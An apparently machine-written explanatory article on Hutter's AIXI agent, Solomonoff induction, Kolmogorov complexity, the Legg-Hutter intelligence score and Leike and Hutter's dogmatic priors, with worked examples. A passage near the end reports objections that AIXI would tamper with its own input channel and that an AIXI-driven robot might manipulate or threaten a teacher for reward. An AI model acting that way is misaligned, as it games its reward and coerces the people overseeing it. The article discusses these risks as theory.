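# AIXI, the universal agent, and the search for policies by enumerating programs

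## Agents, environments and the universal prior

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. It starts without knowing what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its experience, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. No computer can carry this out exactly. Hutter offered AIXI as a statement of the problem of artificial intelligence, assuming unlimited computing power.

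A related procedure also enumerates programs, but it treats each one as a possible way for an agent to behave and keeps one that works well enough. Both procedures draw on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) and on the theory of computation.

### Actions, percepts and value

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides time into cycles. In each cycle the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which together make up a percept. The environment is everything outside the agent, whether that is a chess opponent, a stock market or a person at a keyboard. All the actions and percepts so far form the history, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. A thermostat's policy depends only on the latest temperature reading, but a policy can depend on the whole history.

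The value of a policy is the total reward it will collect, on average, from a given point on. An average is necessary because the environment may be random or the agent may be unsure which environment it faces. In both cases, one multiplies the total reward in each possible environment by the probability of that environment and adds up the results.

Value is a total, so an agent that maximizes it takes later rewards into account. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the example of chess, where a reward of 1 arrives only at the end of a won game. An agent that considered only its next reward would play terribly, because almost no move brings one.

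How far ahead to count rewards is a separate choice. The simplest option is a fixed lifetime of m cycles, with value r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ. If there is no fixed end, two policies could both have infinite totals, so their totals would not show which is better. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward of cycle t by a weight γₜ, where the weights for all future cycles have a finite sum. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) treats a fixed lifetime as a special case of discounting, with γₜ equal to 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and divides the discounted total by the sum of the remaining weights to keep value between 0 and 1.

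The choice of horizon can reverse a decision. Suppose policy A earns 1 immediately and nothing in the next two cycles, while policy B earns nothing at first and then 1 in each of the next two. Over a lifetime of three equally weighted cycles, B is better because it earns 2 and A earns 1. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, A is better because it is worth 1 and B is worth 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, before any normalization. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the horizon as the only nontrivial choice that the definition of AIXI leaves open, but the choice of reference machine, discussed below, has turned out to be more troublesome than that suggests.

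If the agent knew its environment, and if actions, percepts and lifetime were all finite, the best policy would be easy to define, and one could find it, given enough time, by checking all of the finitely many policies. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know its environment, so it needs a list of candidate environments and a starting weight for each.

### Programs and their lengths

For AIXI the candidates are computer programs. The standard formal model of a program is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with an endless tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. At each step the machine follows a rule to write a symbol or move its head, and it halts when no rule applies. Alan Turing argued in 1936 that such machines can calculate whatever a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. He also showed that a single universal machine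 can imitate any other, given a description of that machine and its input. The universal machine can be pictured as a computer running Python, with memory that can grow without limit.

Weighting programs by length requires that no valid program be the beginning of another. A set of bit strings with this property is called prefix-free. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) uses the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 as an example. A reader can split the stream 0111010110 into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110 without separators, because each codeword is recognizable as soon as its last bit arrives.

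Prefix-freeness also ensures that the weights sum to at most 1. A codeword of length l gets the weight 2^-l, the chance that a series of fair coin flips begins with it. The codewords 0, 10 and 110 get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8, and adding the codeword 111 brings the total to 1. No series of flips can begin with two different codewords, since one of them would then be the beginning of the other. The codewords are therefore mutually exclusive events, so their chances sum to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality, and it holds for infinite sets too. If every binary string were allowed as a codeword, the sum would be infinite, because the strings of each length contribute 1 in total. Solomonoff's first attempt at a prior had this problem, as Bédard explains.

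Program length also measures how complicated a thing is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, called the reference machine, print x and halt. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random number of a thousand digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but a program that prints the random number has to contain the number itself.

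The value of K depends on the reference machine, but the invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two standard reference machines, there is a constant c such that their values of K for the same string never differ by more than c bits. For example, Python can run any Lisp program if a Lisp interpreter written in Python comes in front of it. The interpreter's length is the same for every string, so K measured in Python exceeds K measured in Lisp by at most that length. The same argument works in the other direction. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the theorem independently in the 1960s.

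A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string of a million bits, but it dominates the complexity of a string of twelve. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) warns that two machines may even rank short strings in different orders. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Even a difference of 100 bits in length changes the weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

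For any string, however irregular, one can build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1 bit. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a philosophical nuisance that arises only on contrived machines. They propose calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but concede that no such agreement exists and that choosing the "most natural" machine would be circular. Sterkenburg (2026) goes further in *Solomonoff induction*, arguing that any prior expresses assumptions about the world that have no absolute justification, so in that sense no prior is universal. Sterkenburg seems right about an agent's early beliefs, which depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. The defence of the theory is that this choice matters less and less as data come in, which has been proved for prediction.

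### Predicting with all programs at once

Ray Solomonoff, who founded this field in the 1960s, proposed feeding coin flips to a universal machine as if they were a program. The prior probability of a bit string x is then the chance that the machine's output begins with x. Since each program of length l turns up with chance 2^-l, this probability equals the sum of 2^-l over all programs whose output begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter see two old maxims in this prior. It gives every program some weight, in line with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data, and it gives short programs the most weight, in line with Ockham's preference for simple theories.

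A toy machine with only four programs shows how learning works. (It is far from universal, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Program | Starting weight | Output | Share after seeing 01 | Share after seeing 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 000000… | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 010101… | 1/2 | 1 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 011011… | 1/4 | 0 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 01, then nothing more | 1/4 | 0 |

All four outputs start with 0, so the first bit leaves the weights unchanged. The second bit is 1, which rules out program 0 and removes half the total weight. The remaining programs have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1/2. Dividing each by 1/2 gives the shares in the fourth column. The predictor now assigns probability 1/2 to another 0 and 1/4 to a 1. If the next bit is 0, only program 10 remains, and every later prediction is certain and correct.

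This update only eliminates programs and rescales the weights of the rest, which stay the same relative to one another. Hutter (2012) points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI learns in the same way, by discarding programs once they become inconsistent with the history. An equivalent version of the prior mixes probabilistic laws instead of deterministic programs. In that version, the data usually shift weight gradually toward the laws under which the data were more likely.

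In the deterministic case, if a program of length l generates the data, the predictor gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most l times, however long the sequence. The generating program is never eliminated, so the total weight of the surviving programs never falls below its weight, 2^-l. That total starts at 1 or less, and each such prediction reduces it by at least half, so there can be at most l of them. In the toy example, the true program, 10, has two bits, and the predictor was unsure exactly twice.

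*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states a more general form of this bound. It measures loss by the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. Solomonoff's predictor may do worse than a rival machine on a particular sequence, but its extra loss is always smaller than the length, in bits, of the program that simulates the rival on the reference machine. The choice of reference machine therefore matters less in the long run, because a bad choice makes that program longer by a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence is.

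Solomonoff proved a similar result for random data. If the data come from any probability law that a program can calculate, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones, and the expected sum of squared errors over an infinite future is finite. The limit on that sum is proportional to the complexity of the law. Leike and Hutter give a version in terms of mistakes. If a predictor that knows the law makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E. These results are stated in terms of the number of observations and don't account for computing time. They also concern a predictor that only observes, and the problem is harder for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

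### Programs that stop printing

The fourth program in the table prints 01 and then nothing. Someone watching it run could not tell whether it had finished printing or was in the middle of a long calculation, and no general method can settle such questions. Turing proved this for the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this. If all programs are numbered, we can write a program D that takes a number and uses H to check whether the program with that number halts on its own number. If it does, D loops forever; otherwise, D halts. D has a number too, and when run on that number, it halts if and only if it does not halt. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

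K is uncomputable for a related reason. If some program could compute K, a slightly longer one could go through all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But this second program would be far shorter than a million bits, so it would print a string that, by the definition of K, no program of its length can print.

Solomonoff's prior cannot be computed exactly either, but one can approximate it from below. One runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, and so on. Once a program has printed output that begins with x, one adds its weight to a running total. The total never falls, and it gets as close to the true probability of x as one likes. But nobody can tell how close it is at any given moment, because a short program, which has a large weight, may print nothing for a billion steps and then print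 x on the next.

Programs that stop printing also make the probabilities of a string's continuations add up to less than the probability of the string itself. In the toy example, the string 01 has probability 1/2, while its two continuations, 010 and 011, have 1/4 and 1/8. An ordinary probability measure would divide the whole 1/2 between the continuations, but here 1/8 is lost because program 111 stops after printing 01. A function that allows such losses but no gains is called a semimeasure. Rescaling can correct the loss by dividing the two continuations' probabilities by their sum, 3/8, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. But Leike and Hutter report that the rescaled prior can no longer be approximated from below.

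The other option is to give the missing probability a meaning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats a semimeasure as describing an output tape that may end up holding a finite or an infinite string. An agent whose percepts end also stops receiving rewards, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses earlier work that interprets the missing probability as the chance of death, after which every reward is zero. No future is worse than death when rewards lie between 0 and 1, but an agent whose rewards were all negative would have reason to seek it.

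### Worlds and ways of acting

So far each program has printed a string on its own, but a program that describes an agent's environment must also read the agent's actions. Hutter models this as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent's machine writes an action on one tape. The environment's machine reads it and writes a percept on the other tape, which the agent's machine reads before it acts again. Each machine also has a private work tape. The arrangement is symmetrical except that only the environment sends a reward.

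The agent and the environment each run a program with a length in bits, so the two kinds of program are easy to confuse. An environment program describes a possible world by producing percepts in response to actions, while a policy program describes a way of acting by producing actions in response to percepts. An environment program of length l has a weight of 2^-l, which represents a degree of belief. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts it in a restatement of AIXI, less complex environments are exponentially more likely at the outset. The weighted sum of all these environments is the mixture environment, ξ, and AIXI plans its actions as though ξ were the true environment.

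Suppose an agent has two buttons. "The left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0" describes a world, while "press the left button in every cycle" describes a policy. If the agent presses left and receives 0, the world program contradicts the history, so its weight drops to zero. The result doesn't contradict the policy program, which might still be the best policy available despite the poor reward in that cycle. Adding up the weights of the remaining world programs gives the probability of what will happen next, but a sum of 2^-l over policy programs is not such a probability. The value 2^-l can still be used to decide how much time to spend testing each policy.

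## How to calculate AIXI's next action

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000) combined decision theory with Solomonoff's theory. Decision theory already specified the best action for an agent that knows the probability of each possible response from its environment. Solomonoff's theory dealt with unknown sources of data, but only for an observer who has no influence on them. Hutter kept the formula from decision theory and replaced the known probabilities with the universal prior. The paper called the resulting agent AIξ and its rewards "credits"; later work spelled out the Greek letter to give AIXI. Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) developed the theory at length, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the overview written in 2003, was published in a collection in 2007. *An Introduction to Universal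 Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a gentler textbook that also covers progress in the twenty years after the 2005 book.

### The formula, from the inside out

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the whole definition in one line. In slightly simplified notation, AIXI's action in cycle k of a lifetime of m cycles is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^-l(q)

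Here a, e and r are actions, percepts and rewards, and the brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The final sum covers every program q that prints the percepts e₁ to eₘ when the reference machine runs it with the actions a₁ to aₘ. The length of q in bits is l(q).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. A possible future is a particular series of actions and percepts from now until cycle m. The last sum is over the programs that reproduce the real history so far and would then produce this future. It excludes any program that contradicts a past percept, so AIXI needs no separate rule for learning. Each remaining program contributes 2^-l(q), and the total is the weight of that future in the mixture environment ξ. Multiplying this weight by the future's total reward gives the amount it adds to the value of the actions leading to it.

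AIXI then works backwards from the last cycle. For each action it could take in that cycle, it adds up the results over all the percepts that might follow, which amounts to averaging them, and it keeps the best action. It uses the value of that action to do the same for the cycle before. When it reaches the present cycle, argmax returns the best action instead of its value. Computer scientists call this alternation of maximizing and averaging expectimax. It resembles the minimax method of chess programs, but minimax scores each move by the opponent's most damaging reply, while expectimax weights every reply by its probability.

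The programs in the formula are deterministic, but mixtures of them can represent random environments. Over three cycles, a slot machine that pays out at random behaves like a mixture of eight deterministic machines, one for each possible sequence of wins and losses.

### Three worlds and three cycles

Suppose an agent has two actions, L and R, and a lifetime of three cycles. Its percepts consist only of rewards, and only three programs could be its environment. (The real AIXI would consider infinitely many.)

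| World | Length | Weight | Reward for L | Reward for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| q2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| q3 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1, until the first R | 0, and the first R ends all reward for good |

If the agent starts with L in q1 or q3, it gets a reward of 1. It should then play L twice more, because R gives no reward in either world, for a total reward of 3. These two worlds contribute (1/4 + 1/16) × 3 = 0.9375. In q2, L gives no reward, so the agent knows that it is in q2 and plays R twice for a total reward of 2. This contributes 1/8 × 2 = 0.25. Starting with L is therefore worth 0.9375 + 0.25 = 1.1875.

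If the agent starts with R and gets a reward, it is in q2. It keeps playing R and collects a total reward of 3, which contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375. If R gives no reward, the agent is in q1 or q3 and should switch to L. In q1 it collects 2 in the remaining cycles, which contributes 1/4 × 2 = 0.5. In q3 it collects nothing, because it has already triggered the trap. The expected total for starting with R is 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875, which is less than the total for starting with L, so AIXI plays L.

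The weights of the three worlds add up to 7/16 instead of 1, so these values must be divided by 7/16 to get the expected total reward, which is 2.71 for starting with L and 2.0 for starting with R. Hutter leaves this division out of the formula because dividing both values by the same number doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose that L gives a reward. World q2 is ruled out, and q1 and q3 keep their weights of 1/4 and 1/16, or shares of 0.8 and 0.2. In the second cycle, L is worth 2, since it will give a reward in both remaining cycles in either world. R is worth only 0.8, because it gives no reward immediately and L would then give one in the third cycle with probability 0.8. AIXI therefore plays L in both remaining cycles.

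The order of maximizing and averaging matters. If the agent had to fix all three actions in advance, its best choice would be L every time, with an expected total of 2.14. If it could see which world was real before acting, it would always collect 3. AIXI's expected total of 2.71 lies between these figures because AIXI can respond to a percept, but only after it arrives.

### Choosing among whole policies

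The formula above is the iterative form, which chooses actions one cycle at a time. Hutter also gives a functional form, which compares complete policies:

p = argmax(p) Σ(q) 2^-l(q) × V(p, q)

V(p, q) is the total reward that policy p collects in world q from the current cycle to the end of the lifetime. The sum is over the programs q that fit the history, and the maximum is over the policies p that would have taken the same actions as the agent so far. AIXI takes the maximizing policy's next action, then repeats the calculation with the new percept.

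Four of the possible policies for the three worlds give these results:

| Policy | Reward in q1 | Reward in q2 | Reward in q3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.9375 |
| Always R | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Start with L, switch to R if L pays nothing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.1875 |
| Start with R, switch to L if R pays nothing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.875 |

The two policies that respond to the first reward have the same values as the two opening actions in the iterative calculation. Writing a policy as a lookup table shows why this always happens. For three cycles and two possible rewards, the table has one entry for the first action, two for the second action (one for each possible first reward) and four for the third. Each of the seven entries can be L or R, which makes 2^7 = 128 policies. The entry for "L has just produced a reward" matters only in futures where L has produced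 one, and the entry for "L has produced none" matters only in the others. Choosing the best action for each entry separately therefore gives the best table overall. Expectimax does this, starting with the last entries.

Choosing the best function from percepts to actions and then summing over percepts gives the same result as choosing the best action separately for each percept and then summing. Hutter uses this fact to prove the equivalence for an agent with two cycles left, and notes that the general proof differs only in its messier notation.

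The two forms agree but require very different amounts of computation. With ten cycles instead of three, a policy table has 1,023 entries, so there are about 10^308 policies to compare, while the expectimax tree has 4^10 paths, or about a million. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore uses the iterative form for most explicit calculations and the functional form for theoretical arguments and for building a version of AIXI with limited computing time.

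The weights 2^-l apply only to worlds, so AIXI will choose a policy that takes a million lines to write down over "always L" if the longer policy's expected reward is even slightly higher.

Recent papers often define AIXI through the mixture ξ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls AIXI the optimal policy in ξ, where ξ may combine any countable class of environments with any positive weights. This is the functional form again, with the sum over programs included in ξ.

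### Long programs, exploration and traps

AIXI considers longer programs as well as the shortest one. In the example, the best policy that starts with L earns 1 more than the best policy that starts with R if q1 is real, 1 less if q2 is real, and 3 more if q3 is real. Multiplying these differences by the programs' weights gives 0.25, -0.125 and 0.1875, which add up to L's lead of 0.3125. The longest program, q3, has only a seventh of the total weight but accounts for 60% of the lead, because the difference between the two policies is largest if q3 is real.

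Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website that demonstrates AIXI and its relatives, describes the minimum description length (MDL) agent, which, unlike AIXI, relies only on the shortest program that the history has not ruled out. It acts as though that program were certainly the real environment. In the example, it would also start with L, since L is best in q1. If R's reward in q2 were 5 instead of 1, the MDL agent would still start with L, because q1 would still be the shortest program. AIXI would start with R, since starting with L would be worth 2.1875 and starting with R would be worth 2.375. AIXI switches to R when R's reward in q2 exceeds 3.5. The MDL agent has another weakness in random environments, where evidence may make a bad hypothesis very improbable but never impossible. Since the agent drops only hypotheses with a probability of exactly zero, it may keep following a bad one because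 it is simple.

The same change of reward shows what makes AIXI explore. AIXI tries R if what it might find there is worth more, on average, than what it gives up. It has no separate curiosity and no rule for trying new actions at random. With the original rewards, it never tries R once L has produced a reward, so it still assigns the trap a probability of 0.2 at the end of its life. It would have to play R and then L to find out whether the trap exists, but knowing wouldn't help it, since L is the best action in both worlds.

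This policy is sensible in the example, but it can work badly over a long life. Aslanides notes that one can construct environments in which an agent of this kind explores too little and never discovers a better policy. One alternative is a knowledge-seeking agent, which values information about its environment instead of reward. In the three worlds, such an agent would play R and then L before its time ran out. It would always find out which world it was in, but it would also spring the trap whenever q3 was real.

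AIXI compares policies by calculating what each would earn in each world program. It finds that always playing R would earn nothing in q3, but this calculation can't spring a real trap, because the real environment receives only one action per cycle. A search that tests policies in the real environment lacks this protection. The protection also depends on which worlds are in the mixture. If q3 were missing, the calculation would not reveal a trap.

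### What the user must decide

The formula determines AIXI's behaviour only once someone has chosen a set of actions, a set of percepts, a reference machine, a horizon and a source of rewards. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* requires the sets of actions and percepts to be finite, so that a best action always exists and the averages are well defined. Hutter still has in mind percepts as rich as video images, with 2^65536 possible combinations of action and percept, and a lifetime of perhaps 2^32 cycles, so hardly any situation occurs twice. Many learning algorithms estimate a situation's value from repeated encounters with it, but AIXI doesn't need repetition because it treats the entire history as its situation.

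A different reference machine could give the three worlds different weights and make R the better opening. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that some choices of reference machine keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

The horizon determines how much exploration is worthwhile. In a new pair of worlds, L always gives a reward of 1/2 per cycle. R always gives 0 in one world, which has a share of 0.8, and always gives 1 in the other, which has a share of 0.2. An agent that tries R first can switch to L if R gives 0. Over three cycles, always playing L yields a total reward of 1.5 and trying R first yields 1.4 on average, so the agent should play L. Over ten cycles, always playing L yields 5 and trying R first yields 5.6 on average, so the agent should try R. The two strategies are equally good over four cycles.

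If the agent has a fixed lifetime, its calculation in each later cycle agrees with its original plan. If it instead looks a set number of cycles ahead, each cycle adds new rewards to the calculation, and the agent may abandon its earlier plan.

Discounting avoids a fixed end but adds its own assumptions. Geometric discounting multiplies the weight of a reward by the same factor γ for each cycle of delay, which makes sense if the agent has a probability γ of surviving each cycle. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks roughly 100 cycles ahead throughout its life. If the weight of cycle t is instead 1/t², the agent looks further ahead as it ages. At cycle 100, a reward at cycle 141 counts half as much as an immediate one, and at cycle 10,000 the halfway point is around cycle 14,100. Hutter compares this with people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*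 favours a weight of 2^-K(t) for cycle t, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. This makes the agent least shortsighted, because its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

Removing the horizon altogether can leave an agent with no reward. Hutter imagines an agent that earns s² days of paid holiday by working for s days in a row without reward. If it will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would give it only 72 days off. The longer its life, the longer it should work before resting. An agent with an infinite life can always gain by putting off the holiday for another day, so it works forever and earns nothing. Judging policies by their average reward over an infinite future doesn't help either, because any finite number of wasted cycles leaves the average unchanged.

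Hutter was unsure whether the horizon was a minor detail, if long enough, or a central problem for any planning agent. Both examples suggest that it is more than a minor detail. In the first, the horizon determines whether the agent explores. In the second, the agent's behaviour with a finite lifetime, however long, never comes close to its behaviour with an infinite one.

The reward signal defines what the agent is trying to achieve. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choice, because it doubles the value of every policy. Adding or subtracting a constant can matter if the environment may end. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weight of cycle t is 2^-t. If the end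 means death, with no further reward, always playing safe has a value of 1 and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes these values to -2 and -1/3, so taking the risk becomes better, because death prevents further negative rewards.

### Utilities in place of rewards

Even with carefully chosen rewards, AIXI maximizes the signal it receives, which may not match what the signal was meant to measure. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objected that AIXI would tamper with its own input channel if it could, to observe good things instead of bringing them about. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* says that a robot controlled by AIXI might manipulate or threaten a teacher to get more reward.

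In December 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to a wide class of goals in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. The agent keeps the mixture of environments and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Percepts no longer need to contain a reward. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which the utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards.

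Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount rewards can press a button once, in any cycle t, for a reward of 1 - 1/t. Pressing in cycle 10 gives 0.9 and pressing in cycle 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more cycle always gives a higher reward, but waiting forever gives nothing, so no policy is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that the amount by which future events can change a history's utility shrinks to zero as the history gets longer. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition.

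The new agent also needs a utility for histories that break off, because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. One can treat the break as death and assign a utility to the finite history. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating it as ignorance: the program has stopped making predictions, and anything might follow. A cautious agent would then assume the worst possible continuation. In the example of the safe and risky actions, with the original rewards of 1 and 2, the worst continuation after a break still gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. Always taking the risk then has a value of 4/3 instead of 2/3, which is better than playing safe. If no reward is negative and zero is a possible reward, the two interpretations give the same value, since the worst continuation and death both give zero reward. Wyeth and Hutter find no strong argument that a break usually means death, but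 they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

A utility function over histories only partly answers Mennen's objection. Histories contain only actions and percepts, so two worlds that look the same to the agent throughout its life receive the same utility, even if one is a deception the agent arranged for itself. Wyeth writes in *AIXI with general utility functions* that safety was a large part of the motivation for the work, but expects a utility function that is both safe and useful to be hard to write down, and does not propose one.

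## How far AIXI can serve as a standard for other agents

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own weighting of environments. This expected reward is an average over environments, so another policy may do better in a particular one. In the example with three worlds, "always R" collects 3 in world q2, where AIXI collects 2.

AIXI also learns to predict how well it will do. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof from Hutter's 2005 book that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. The result does not cover actions that AIXI avoids, such as R in the example once L has produced a reward.

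### The Legg-Hutter score

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that applies to any agent. They had surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, according to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. From these they distilled the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of a policy π is

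Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment here includes both the rules of a world and what earns a reward in it, so playing chess and writing a novel can each be an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ on the reference machine.

The factor 2^-K(μ) gives an environment with a complexity of 10 bits 1,024 times the weight of one with 20 bits. Since the weights have a finite sum, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of any agent's score. Giving simpler environments more weight is unusual for a test, where one might expect harder questions to earn more marks. However, the score rates agents and does not measure the difficulty of any single environment.

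This weighted sum is essentially the policy's value in the mixture environment ξ. AIXI maximizes that value, so it has the highest score. If rewards are discounted and value always lies between 0 and 1, as in later versions of the measure, no agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always gives reward 1, whatever the agent does, and another always gives 0. An agent that minimizes expected reward has the lowest score. It is no easier to build than AIXI, because replacing each reward r with 1 - r turns one into the other.

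### A change of reference machine

Both AIXI and the score depend on the reference machine. Suppose another machine can run world q2 as a program of 1 bit instead of 3, while q1 and q3 stay at 2 and 4 bits. The weight of q2 rises from 1/8 to 1/2. Starting with L still gets 0.9375 from q1 and q3, and now gets 1/2 × 2 = 1 from q2, for a total of 1.9375. Starting with R gets 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 from q2 and 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 from q1, for a total of 2.0.

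Apart from a constant factor, these totals are Legg-Hutter scores for a universe of three environments:

| Policy | Score if q2 has 3 bits | Score if q2 has 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| Always R | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| Start with L, switch to R if L pays nothing | 1.1875 | 1.9375 |
| Start with R, switch to L if R pays nothing | 0.875 | 2.0 |

On the new machine, AIXI starts with R. If q3 is the true world, this action triggers the trap and AIXI earns nothing, whereas on the old machine it would have earned 3. Among the simpler policies, "always R" also moves from last place to well ahead of "always L".

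The change has to be fairly large to have this effect. If q2 were 2 bits long, L would still score higher, 1.4375 to 1.25. The lifetime also matters. With the new weights and five cycles instead of three, AIXI would start with L again, because it would lose more reward in the trap.

A bad reference machine causes a predictor a limited amount of extra error, which further data correct. AIXI cannot recover this way in world q3, because after one action there is no reward left to collect, however much it learns. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem of the kind that holds for Kolmogorov complexity.

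### Dogmatic priors

Besides misleading AIXI about its first action, a bad machine can make it follow almost any policy without ever testing an alternative. World q3 has the structure needed for this. As long as the agent plays L, q3 behaves exactly like q1, so playing L never changes their relative weights. An agent that gave q3 nearly all the weight would avoid R because of the trap, and its experience with L could never make the trap seem less likely.

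Leike and Hutter build the general version in three steps:

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν from it. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture in which ν has a weight of 1/2 and ξ has a weight of ε/2. Every environment with a positive weight in ξ still has one, so the new mixture is universal too.

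Suppose AIXI uses the new mixture and has followed π so far. Because ν and ξ gave every percept the same probability, their shares are still 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ, or about 99% and 1% for ε = 0.01. Continuing with π has the same value in both. Deviating has a value of 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its average value is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as the original mixture ξ gives π a value above 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, since the fear of "hell" keeps the agent faithful to an arbitrary ideology.

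The resulting behaviour can be very poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets every third bit right has an average reward of 1/3. That is high enough to keep a dogmatic AIXI following the policy, although guessing at random would average 1/2. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI may play any one of them forever if it pays something. The threat of punishment fails to keep the agent on the policy only when the policy's expected reward is close to zero or when the agent looks just one cycle ahead, so that future punishment doesn't count.

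Under Rathmanner and Hutter's test, a machine is natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. This test does little to exclude dogmatic machines. Leike and Hutter estimate that running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01. Running the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes roughly as many extra bits as the programs that describe the ordinary machine, π and ε. If π is simple, both interpreters can be short.

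A second construction, the indifference prior, works for any fixed lifetime of m cycles. With two actions, the machine treats the first m bits of each program as a key. In each cycle where the key has a 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing them to the rest of the program. All keys have equal weight, so every series of actions leads to the same distribution of percepts. Every policy is then optimal, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural than the first, because all its programs are longer than m bits.

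These constructions also undermine the score. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can follow a policy so bad that its score on an ordinary machine is arbitrarily close to the minimum. An unchanged AIXI also scores close to the minimum if the score gives nearly all its weight to a world where AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. Conversely, every computable policy, even "do nothing", scores close to the maximum on some machine.

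### Pareto optimality

In 2002, Hutter offered another defence of AIXI by proving that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The definition does not mention weights, so it seems not to depend on the choice of machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

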